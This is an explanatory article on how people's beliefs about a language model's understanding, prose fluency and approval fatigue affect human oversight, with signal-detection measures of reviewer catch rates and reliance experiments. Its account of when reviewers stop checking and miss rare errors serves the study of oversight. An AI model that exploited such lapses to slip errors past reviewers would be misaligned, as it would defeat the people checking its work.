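# How Belief in a Language Model's Understanding Affects Human Oversight

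## What is at issue when a person oversees a model that writes fluently?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and can correct or stop it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make this harder because their prose is usually clear and confident whether or not its content is right. A person checking it may miss an error because the text reads well or because they believe the model understands the subject. They may also be tired, or have grown less careful after a long run of good answers. The cause matters to developers and regulators because both rely on human reviewers to catch problems that testing missed.

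In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a property manager asks a language model to summarise a forty-page commercial lease. The summary is well organised and easy to follow, but it gives the tenant's notice period as three months. The lease, which she has open in another window, sets it at six months in clause 31. Her job is to check the summary before it goes to the client. She reads it through, finds nothing odd and approves it. She had the lease and the knowledge to catch the error, and looking up the clause would have taken two minutes.

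The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The second finding is a correlation, because the experiment did not assign people their attitudes, but it suggests that attitude may be a cause of missed corrections separate from effort.

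### What the job requires

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. People oversee language models at three points. During training, people rate or compare outputs, and developers adjust the model towards what the raters preferred. In everyday use, somebody reads an answer before acting on it, as the property manager did. When the model works as an agent, it carries out many steps, such as editing files or making payments, with little direction, and the software may pause until a person approves the next step.

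In each setting the reviewer has to suspect that something might be wrong, know enough to recognise the error, have access to the evidence, and have the time and authority to say no. With agents, the person approving a step also has to keep track of the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what the step might cause, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to help with this. They also argue that governance frameworks give little guidance on whether a person can realistically do what the frameworks require at every decision. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires that overseers can interpret outputs, override them and stay alert to their own overreliance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts part of this argument, stating that people cannot approve each action as agents' chains of action grow longer, so human decisions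 have to be focused on actions that are high-risk or hard to reverse.

The property manager had everything on the list except suspicion. Beliefs about the model and the style of its prose might plausibly explain why reviewers miss errors like hers, which they could have found. Errors that reviewers lack the knowledge to find are a separate problem.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

*Attribution of understanding* is a person's belief that a model grasps what it is talking about, such as the belief that it knows, reasons or plans. The manager attributes understanding if she thinks the model "knows leases". *Anthropomorphism* is broader and means ascribing any human trait or mental state, including kindness, moods and loneliness, to something that is not human. The two overlap, but a person can find a chatbot warm and still not trust it with a contract, or think it understands contract law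 in some machine way and see nothing human in it.

Both of those are beliefs about the model. *Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes in the text. Short sentences and familiar words raise it. The lease summary would be just as easy to read if the manager didn't know who or what wrote it. This ease is dangerous because people often mistake it for truth or quality.

*Automation bias* is a pattern in how people use an automated aid, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that it covers. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when the manager puts three months in the client's calendar. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag, as when the summary leaves out a penalty clause and the manager never looks for one. *Complacency* means giving less attention to whatever the automation is handling, according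 to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises. It may cause no errors for months if the aid happens to be right. Automation bias can also occur without complacency. The manager might pay attention, read clause 31 and see "six months", but still follow the model's wrong advice because she decides that it must have taken account of some later amendment.

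*Trust* is an attitude toward a model, while *reliance* is whether a person accepts, edits or rejects its output. People's reliance often doesn't match their trust. A reviewer who says she distrusts AI may accept every summary when she is busy, and one who trusts it completely may still check each figure because the firm requires it. *Overreliance* means accepting output that is wrong. *Disuse* means rejecting output that is right, and false alarms often cause it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong. Low trust isn't enough to achieve this, because a reviewer who rejects everything avoids overreliance but also rejects the output that is right.

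### Where the ideas come from

The worry that people will read understanding into a program is sixty years old. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program at MIT that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned a sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank and applied a template attached to that word. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by dropping the opening, swapping the pronouns and putting a stock phrase in front. If it found no keyword, it used a filler such as "Please go on" or something the user had typed earlier.

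The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a shrewd choice because patients assume that a psychiatrist's odd remarks have a purpose. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies the knowledge, insight and reasoning behind the reply. He also noticed how well the impression survives contrary evidence. A speaker may invent a reason for an odd reply, as the manager does with her imaginary amendment, and come away with a higher opinion of the partner. This can continue until the excuses become too many and the impression collapses.

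Weizenbaum reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He had meant to show how superficial conversation with a program was, and the Weizenbaum Institute's *ELIZA* exhibition page records his dismay at how seriously people took it. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture notes on his 1976 book, lists some of the reactions that shocked him: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that the program had solved the problem of understanding language.

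These are anecdotes, and ELIZA made almost no factual claims that a user could have checked. The episode is therefore good evidence that people attribute understanding with very little basis, but it doesn't show that they miss errors as a result. Weizenbaum suspected a connection. He thought that anyone who makes important decisions based on computer output faces the same problem as ELIZA's users, and that the program showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". Current models are competent at many tasks, so it is often reasonable to credit them with competence, but that doesn't establish that a particular detail, such as the notice period in this summary, is correct.

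In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people can treat a computer like a person without believing that it has human qualities. Under their theory, known as "computers are social actors", social cues trigger social habits automatically. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the experimental results.

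A classic 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated it on the same machine and gave it 5.6 on the study's index, while ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room and gave it 4.5, as if they felt freer to be frank. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found a rating of 5.7 in both conditions. She suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, though she allows that today's participants may assume all computers are connected and so have been polite in both rooms. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots are still new enough, and rich enough in social cues, for the CASA theory to apply to them, but this is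 so far only an expectation. If it is right, a reviewer's stated beliefs could be a poor guide to her behaviour, because a chatbot's friendly manner might lead her to judge an answer leniently even while she sincerely denies that there is anyone to be polite to.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who treat anthropomorphism as a belief, proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that people are more prone to it when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they want to deal with that thing effectively, and when they lack company. Waytz's chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* describes the second condition as a desire for control, predictability and understanding. A language model that writes in the first person meets the first condition almost by design, and a reviewer struggling to predict a complicated agent meets the second. The theory also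 allows for individual differences. In the same group's *Who Sees Human?* (2010), a measure of how readily individuals anthropomorphise predicted how much trust and responsibility they placed on an agent, though greater trust does not necessarily mean more missed errors.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the operator's job, mostly in process plants and on flight decks, and does not rely on a theory of what people believe about machines. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so the operator is out of practice when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very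 little happens, and operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but the operator must then judge whether those decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

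*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review three decades later, found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of AI support. Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

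Not all of it applies to text, though. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching displays, whereas a lease summary has something to check on every line. The task is also often possible, since checking one clause is far easier than summarising forty pages. Her advice to engineers that automatic systems should fail obviously does apply, because a wrong notice period in a fluent paragraph looks the same as a right one.

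### Three explanations of lax checking

The property manager may have approved the summary because she believed the model was competent, and so saw no need to check or gave it the benefit of the doubt when something looked odd. This is the belief explanation. Weizenbaum's account suggests it, and it fits the finding that people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Or she may have had no particular opinion of the model, and the paragraph may have seemed correct to her because it was easy to read. If so, she would also have missed the error had a human written it in the same style.

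The remaining explanation is effort and habit. Checking takes time and most summaries are fine, so after approving many harmless requests, reviewers stop looking closely. People who work with AI agents call this *approval fatigue*. Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. Suppose one summary in fifty has an error, an error takes an hour to fix, and a check that would certainly find it takes five minutes. Skipping the check then loses 60/50 = 1.2 minutes on average and saves five. The calculation changes when an error takes days to fix, or when someone other than the reviewer bears the consequences, but a reviewer who has stopped looking will not notice the change.

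The explanations lead to different expectations about the *catch rate*, the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer rejects. The table shows what to expect from each cause when it acts alone.

| What an experimenter changes | If belief is the cause | If ease of reading is the cause | If effort and habit are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers hear about the model's ability, with the text unchanged | Catch rate rises when they think less of the model | No change | Little change |
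| The prose style, with the claims unchanged | No change, unless style alters the belief | Catch rate falls as the text gets smoother | No change, unless style alters the time a check takes |
| The work needed to check a claim | Little change | Little change | Catch rate rises as checking gets cheaper |
| The number of sound outputs before a flawed one | Catch rate falls if the good record raises the belief | No change | Catch rate falls as approval becomes routine |
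| A rest or a change of task | No change | No change | Catch rate recovers, at least in part |

Real experiments seldom separate these causes cleanly. A long run of good outputs forms habits, but it is also evidence that the model is good, so either habit or belief could explain why reviewers catch fewer errors after such a run. A rest break is more informative, because a night's sleep cures tiredness but leaves opinions unchanged. The effects of style are also hard to separate. Smooth prose may raise a reviewer's opinion of the model, and that higher opinion may make a five-minute check seem like a waste of time, in which case easy reading affects belief, which in turn affects effort. An experimenter who varies only the prose and records only how many errors people miss cannot distinguish this sequence from a direct effect of easy reading. Distinguishing them requires measuring what the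 reviewers believed and how long they spent checking. The experiment with 2,784 people supports a role for effort and, more weakly, for belief, but it did not test the effect of easy prose.

The remedy for poor oversight depends on its cause. If the cause is reviewers' belief that the model understands, telling them how often it is wrong should help. That would do little for a reviewer who already knows the error rate and is on her two-hundredth approval of the day. She needs fewer requests, or checks that take less effort. If the problem is that the model's prose is easy to read, the writing needs to change.

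## How can the quality of human oversight be measured?

Researchers need to measure both how often a reviewer catches flawed output and how often she rejects output that was fine, because she could catch every flaw by rejecting everything.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying oversight as *signal detection*. Psychologists use this framework for tasks in which a person has to notice something against a noisy background, such as a tumour on a scan. In review, the signal is a flawed output, and two rates describe the reviewer:

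- the catch rate, H = P(reject | flawed)
- the false-alarm rate, F = P(reject | sound)

Suppose that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Flawed outputs usually leave more than sound ones, but the two overlap, because some correct summaries look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She rejects anything that raises more suspicion than her threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, H and F are enough to calculate how well she tells them apart and where she puts the threshold:

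d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Proportions below one half give negative values, so z(0.10) is about −1.28.

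*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between an overseer's average suspicion of flawed outputs and her average suspicion of sound ones. When d′ is zero, she cannot tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of her threshold for rejecting an output, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means she needs more evidence before she rejects an output, so she accepts more of them. The sign of c depends on what a researcher treats as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the acceptance of correct advice, so there a negative c means a person accepts advice more readily.

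### A reviewer who improves and gets worse

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a hit rate (H) of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10 catches 30 flaws, misses 20 and wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 sound outputs. She judges 885 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, or 88.5%. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.53 and her response bias (c) is about 0.51.

Now suppose she comes to trust the model more. She can recognise a flaw as well as before, so d′ stays the same, but c rises by 0.5. H falls to about 0.40 and F to about 0.04. The table compares her with two less careful reviewers.

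| Reviewer | H | F | Approved | Flaws missed | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 87.5% | 20 | 95 | 88.5% |
| More trusting, same d′ | 0.40 | 0.037 | 94.4% | 30 | 36 | 93.5% |
| Checks half as before, approves the rest unread | 0.30 | 0.05 | 93.8% | 35 | 48 | 91.8% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

Trust raises her accuracy by five percentage points but lets ten more flaws through, so accuracy can improve while safety gets worse. Accuracy mostly reflects how she treats sound outputs because they make up 95% of the total, which is why the reviewer who reads nothing has the highest accuracy in the table.

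Whether the change is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It spares her about 60 false alarms and adds 10 misses, so it is an improvement if a missed flaw does less than six times as much harm as a false alarm. A wrong notice period in a commercial lease surely does more harm than six unnecessary second looks. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same model, in which the best threshold depends on the payoffs. If all mistakes counted equally, as they do in a measure of accuracy, the best c for this reviewer would be about 1.9, and she would catch only one flaw in eight. An employer who rewards reviewers for accuracy therefore gives them a reason to flag fewer problems.

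Equal accuracy can hide different behaviour in real data too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before answering, and another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but the first accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers and the second 46.9%. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.57 for the first group and 0.54 for the second, so the groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They give a c of about 0.39 for the first group and 0.19 for the second, so the people who saw the trace were readier to accept answers. These figures are rough because each group had 25 people.

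*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating the two quantities in general, because the usual performance and reliance measures can hide a shift in people's thresholds.

A reviewer's d′ can change with how much she checks, though. If she trusts the model, she may stop opening the lease, which leaves her with less evidence. The reviewer in the third row of the table checks half the summaries exactly as the original reviewer does and approves the rest unread. Her d′ drops to about 1.12 and her c rises to about 1.08. A fall in d′ may therefore mean that a reviewer is checking less. A rise in c without a fall in d′ may mean that she thinks better of the model, or that false alarms have become more embarrassing at her firm. These measures can narrow down the explanations, but they can't establish the cause on their own.

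### Approval rates and rare errors

A high approval rate proves very little by itself, though people sometimes cite it as proof that reviewers are rubber-stamping. In the example, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 50 outputs at random both approve 95% of outputs, but the second catches only two or three flaws. An approval rate is informative only alongside the model's error rate. If 5% of outputs are flawed and a reviewer approves 98%, she has missed at least 30 flaws per thousand outputs.

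As models err less, approval rates should rise, but reviewers may also become worse at catching the errors that remain. Psychologists have found this *low-prevalence effect* in visual search, where people look for a target among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

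When targets are rare, the change seems to be mostly in the threshold, meaning how much evidence people need before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give another cause in the title of their 60-person experiment, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Mind wandering would fit the effort-and-habit explanation of lax checking better than the belief explanation.

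It is uncertain how far this carries over to reading text. Caruso and colleagues pooled searches of letters, shapes, baggage and medical images, whereas finding a wrong notice period requires reading the words. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback it reversed, and people counted more things as targets as real ones became scarce. The property manager gets almost no feedback, and may learn about the notice period years later, when the tenant leaves. Her threshold might move less than a baggage screener's does in the laboratory, or move the other way.

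Even if the effect carries over in full, better models can still mean fewer undetected errors. Suppose the flaws in 1,000 outputs fall from 50 to 5 and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 0.60 to 0.40. She then misses 3 flaws instead of 20, but she also catches only 2 instead of 30. She therefore adds far less protection than before, which is a problem if the remaining flaws are the serious ones. She also has good reason to lose patience, because at her old rates she would reject just over 100 of the 1,000 outputs and be right about only 3 of them.

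Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their experiment wrong so that they could measure errors efficiently. If reviewers need stronger evidence to flag an error when errors are rare, catch rates from experiments like this will overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a workplace where one output in a hundred is wrong.

### Measures of reliance

Much of the research on AI advice does not use d′ and c. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer after disagreeing. Agreement and switching measure reliance but do not show whether the advice was right.

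Accuracy can also rise merely because people accept more of an AI's recommendations, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, someone who accepts 70% of its recommendations at random will be right 58% of the time. Accepting 90% at random raises that to 66%, although the person's judgement is no better.

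In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) devised two measures to deal with this. For both, the person answers first, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her answer.

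If the property manager reads clause 31, writes down "six months" and sticks to it after seeing the summary, that counts towards her self-reliance. A person who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 72% without highlights and 69% with them. From a single score, readers could have concluded that the highlights made people better at resisting bad advice.

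*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a combined score that rose even though the rate of overriding wrong advice, which matters most for oversight, did not improve. When the experimenters added explanations to an AI's advice, the combined score, overall appropriate reliance, rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

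This pair of measures also misses some errors. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. If the manager misreads the clause as "three months" and the summary agrees, neither measure includes the shared error, although it still reaches the client and would be included in the catch rate.

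Reviewers also seldom write down their own answer before seeing the model's, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. People who do may stick to it. Asking for a first answer is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they can use AI advice. An experiment that asks for one may record more careful behaviour than the same people would show at work.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives it as (B − A)/(R − A), where A is the person's first estimate, R the recommendation and B the final estimate. It is zero if the person ignores the advice and one if they adopt it completely. Suppose the manager values a flat at £1,000 a month, the model recommends £1,400 and she settles on £1,120. Her weight of advice is 120/400 = 0.3, the typical average in such studies.

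An average of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from someone who adopts it completely three times in ten and otherwise ignores it. The second person is a much more dangerous reviewer if those three times include the model's worst mistakes. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice was good, and it has no obvious application to a paragraph of prose.

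### Confidence and stated trust

Other researchers ask people how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the two. In one illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads only the model's explanation puts the chance at 0.95.

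The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. If someone is 90% sure of every answer, her confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, even if 90% of the answers are right and she is therefore perfectly calibrated on average.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the models' accuracy, but neither gap measures oversight by itself. The calibration gap is zero if a model is confidently wrong and the reader is equally confident. Both gaps also depend on what people say about an answer rather than what they do with it. A reviewer who rates a summary as 70% likely to be right might approve it or look up the clause.

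Answers to general questions about trust are even less closely related to behaviour. In the hotel experiment, average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did find that people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation. Colombatto and colleagues also found a mismatch between stated trust and advice-taking.

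Trust scores can fail to predict reliance because a questionnaire usually asks about the system as a whole, whereas a reviewer decides about one output at a time. Schoeffer and colleagues add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Even a trust score that predicted acceptance perfectly wouldn't show whether people were accepting the right outputs.

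### Measuring oversight at work

Regulators face the same choice between measuring what is easy to record and measuring what matters. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments for testing compliance with the EU AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the firm has warned its overseers about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. The property manager's firm could tick every box and still send out the wrong notice period. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while testers recorded whether they detected its errors. This costs much more, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

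To test whether overseers catch flaws, testers need outputs whose flaws they already know. They also have to decide what counts as a flaw, which is harder for prose than for the yes-or-no decisions in most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A summary that omits a penalty clause, for example, might be adequate for an insurer but not for a tenant.

When errors are rare, it is hard to measure precisely what share of them reviewers catch. With 50 known flaws, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. If one output in 200 is flawed, collecting those 50 takes about 10,000 outputs. Testers can plant flaws to collect data faster, but if they plant many, errors are no longer rare, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they normally would.

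## What do people believe models understand, and does the belief predict deference?

Most people credit language models with a fair amount of intelligence and almost no feelings. People who credit them with more intelligence also follow their advice more often, as we would expect if belief in a model's understanding led people to check its work less. It is much less clear that the belief causes the deference, because when experimenters have changed how people think about a model, reliance has usually changed little or not at all.

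### What people attribute to a model

Psychologists measure such beliefs by asking people to what extent something has each of a list of capacities, such as planning, remembering or feeling guilt. They then look at which ratings rise and fall together. Ratings of language models fall into two main groups: *intelligence*, which includes knowing, reasoning and planning, and *experience*, which includes fear, pleasure and hope. The belief that a model understands concerns the first group.

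In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of computing showed a similar split. On a seven-point scale, they rated language models an average of 4.6 for cognitive capacities and 1.8 for emotional ones.

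Blunter questions produce more scepticism. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey that asked AI practitioners and members of the public whether AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half of the respondents strongly rejected both. That might seem to make half the public immune to attributing understanding, but people can reject the word "thought" and still believe that a model knows things. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults about ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 100, 43% of them gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness, yet the average rating for intelligence was 59. (For experience it was 12.)

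There is no sign so far that people attribute more mental capacities to models as the models improve. When Chen and colleagues repeated ten of their questions nine months later, in August 2025, the average cognitive rating had dropped from 5.6 to 5.2. Colombatto and colleagues found that 43% of people denied ChatGPT any consciousness, up from 33% in a survey 13 months earlier. Neither comparison followed the same people over time, so the differences may come from who took part.

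### People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed it more

The 410 participants also took a quiz of 40 questions, such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After answering each one, they saw what looked like ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the participants' first answers.

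The advice contradicted the first answer on 39% of questions, and people switched answers on 58% of those. Their accuracy went from 62.7% to 63.1%, a difference well within chance.

When there are only two options and the advice contradicts the participant, one of them must be right. Since the two were about equally accurate overall, the advice was right in about half of the conflicts. Participants could therefore improve their accuracy only by switching more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The averages imply that they switched in roughly 60% of the conflicts where it was right and 57% of those where it was wrong, a sensitivity (d′) of less than 0.1. This is hardly surprising, because the advice came without reasons or evidence they could check. The quiz therefore mostly measured willingness to defer rather than skill at finding errors.

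People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more, by about three percentage points for every ten points on the intelligence scale. People who rated it higher on experience, crediting it with more feelings, took its advice slightly less, though the statistical support for this was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased. They add that the pattern could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where people might see a capacity for feeling as a qualification.

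People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take more of its advice on factual questions, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link. They did say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). For factual questions, believing that a chatbot is clever looks like a bigger risk than believing it is conscious, though commentators often worry that users who think a chatbot is conscious will believe whatever it tells them.

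Participants who happened to get more accurate advice showed no detectable tendency to take more of it or to rate ChatGPT as more intelligent. Switching was, if anything, slightly more common in the second half of the quiz (60%) than in the first (57%). The quiz gave people feedback only on attention checks, so they had little to learn from. But their opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence must have come from something other than the quality of the answers they saw in the quiz.

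All of this is correlational. People who know little geography may be readier to take advice from anyone and also more impressed by a machine that appears to know some. People who like new technology may rate ChatGPT highly and use it readily without the rating affecting the use. Deferring might also produce the belief, since a person who has just deferred to ChatGPT nine times has a motive to think it clever. Average intelligence ratings were nearly the same whether people gave them after the quiz (60) or before it (58), which counts against this last possibility but does not rule it out for individuals.

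The sample may also understate how careless people are. The researchers excluded 82 people for failing too many attention checks, which asked what ChatGPT had just answered. Such exclusions are normal and make the data cleaner, but they remove inattentive people, who also approve lease summaries outside the study.

### What happens when experimenters change the belief

Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about language models using videos of less than five minutes. The videos drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a complex system by its mechanism, by its purpose, and by its beliefs and intentions. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and a third presented them as companions with intentions. A control group watched no video.

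The companion video raised the average cognitive rating to 5.0, against 4.5 in the other groups, and the emotional rating to 2.2, against 1.6. The other two videos did not change beliefs about mental capacities. Yet trust in the models' output was lowest after the companion video, at 4.3 out of 7, and highest after the tool video, at 4.8.

In a follow-up, 604 people who used language models at most about twice a week watched the same videos or none. They then answered eight obscure questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit the site and then that the government has banned diving there.

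The companion video again raised people's ratings of models' mental abilities, but reliance on Theta hardly differed between groups. People agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and between 74.4% and 75.8% of the time in the other groups, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Belief may still have an effect. In an exploratory analysis of the same data, participants who gave higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, much as Colombatto and colleagues found. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first study. If the correlation were entirely causal, that rise would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues observed a difference of about that size, but their experiment was too small to distinguish it from zero. Their result makes a large effect of the video unlikely but is compatible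 with a small one. It doesn't show what would happen if people's beliefs changed by much more than half a point.

People who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. This was probably not because they attributed less understanding to the model, since the video had not lowered ratings of mental capacities. Perhaps its explanation of how models generate text prepared people for inconsistent answers. The extra suspicion was of little use in the experiment, because a contradictory answer was as likely to be right as a consistent one, and overall people were 45% accurate on both. It would probably help in ordinary work, where a contradiction usually means that something has gone wrong.

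Changing only the words that describe AI seems to have even less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on opinions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, or how well safety testing works. A separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI did change their opinions, so the questions could detect a change. Stone also framed news stories in human or computational terms, which did not change the mental capacities that people ascribed to ChatGPT.

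Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, one with a human-like description and one without. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. There was a possible exception in the first of two rounds, where 54% to 64% of people chose each product described as a thinker as the one they would trust for themselves. That wording comes closest to attributing understanding. However, Inie and colleagues concluded that the combination of product type and wording type mattered more than whether the wording was human-like.

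These wording studies are good evidence that a few human-sounding verbs in an article do not quickly transform what readers think of AI. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because none of them measured whether people accepted or rejected a model's output.

### An exception, and what might explain it

In one experiment, a less human-like presentation clearly changed what people did. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, had 117 people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI. After each problem, participants learned whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours, one easier than the other. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to humans and the harder ones to the AI.

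About half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and their instructions described it as taking actions. The others saw a nameless "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the second. The share that chose the best policy was 55% in the first group and 73% in the second.

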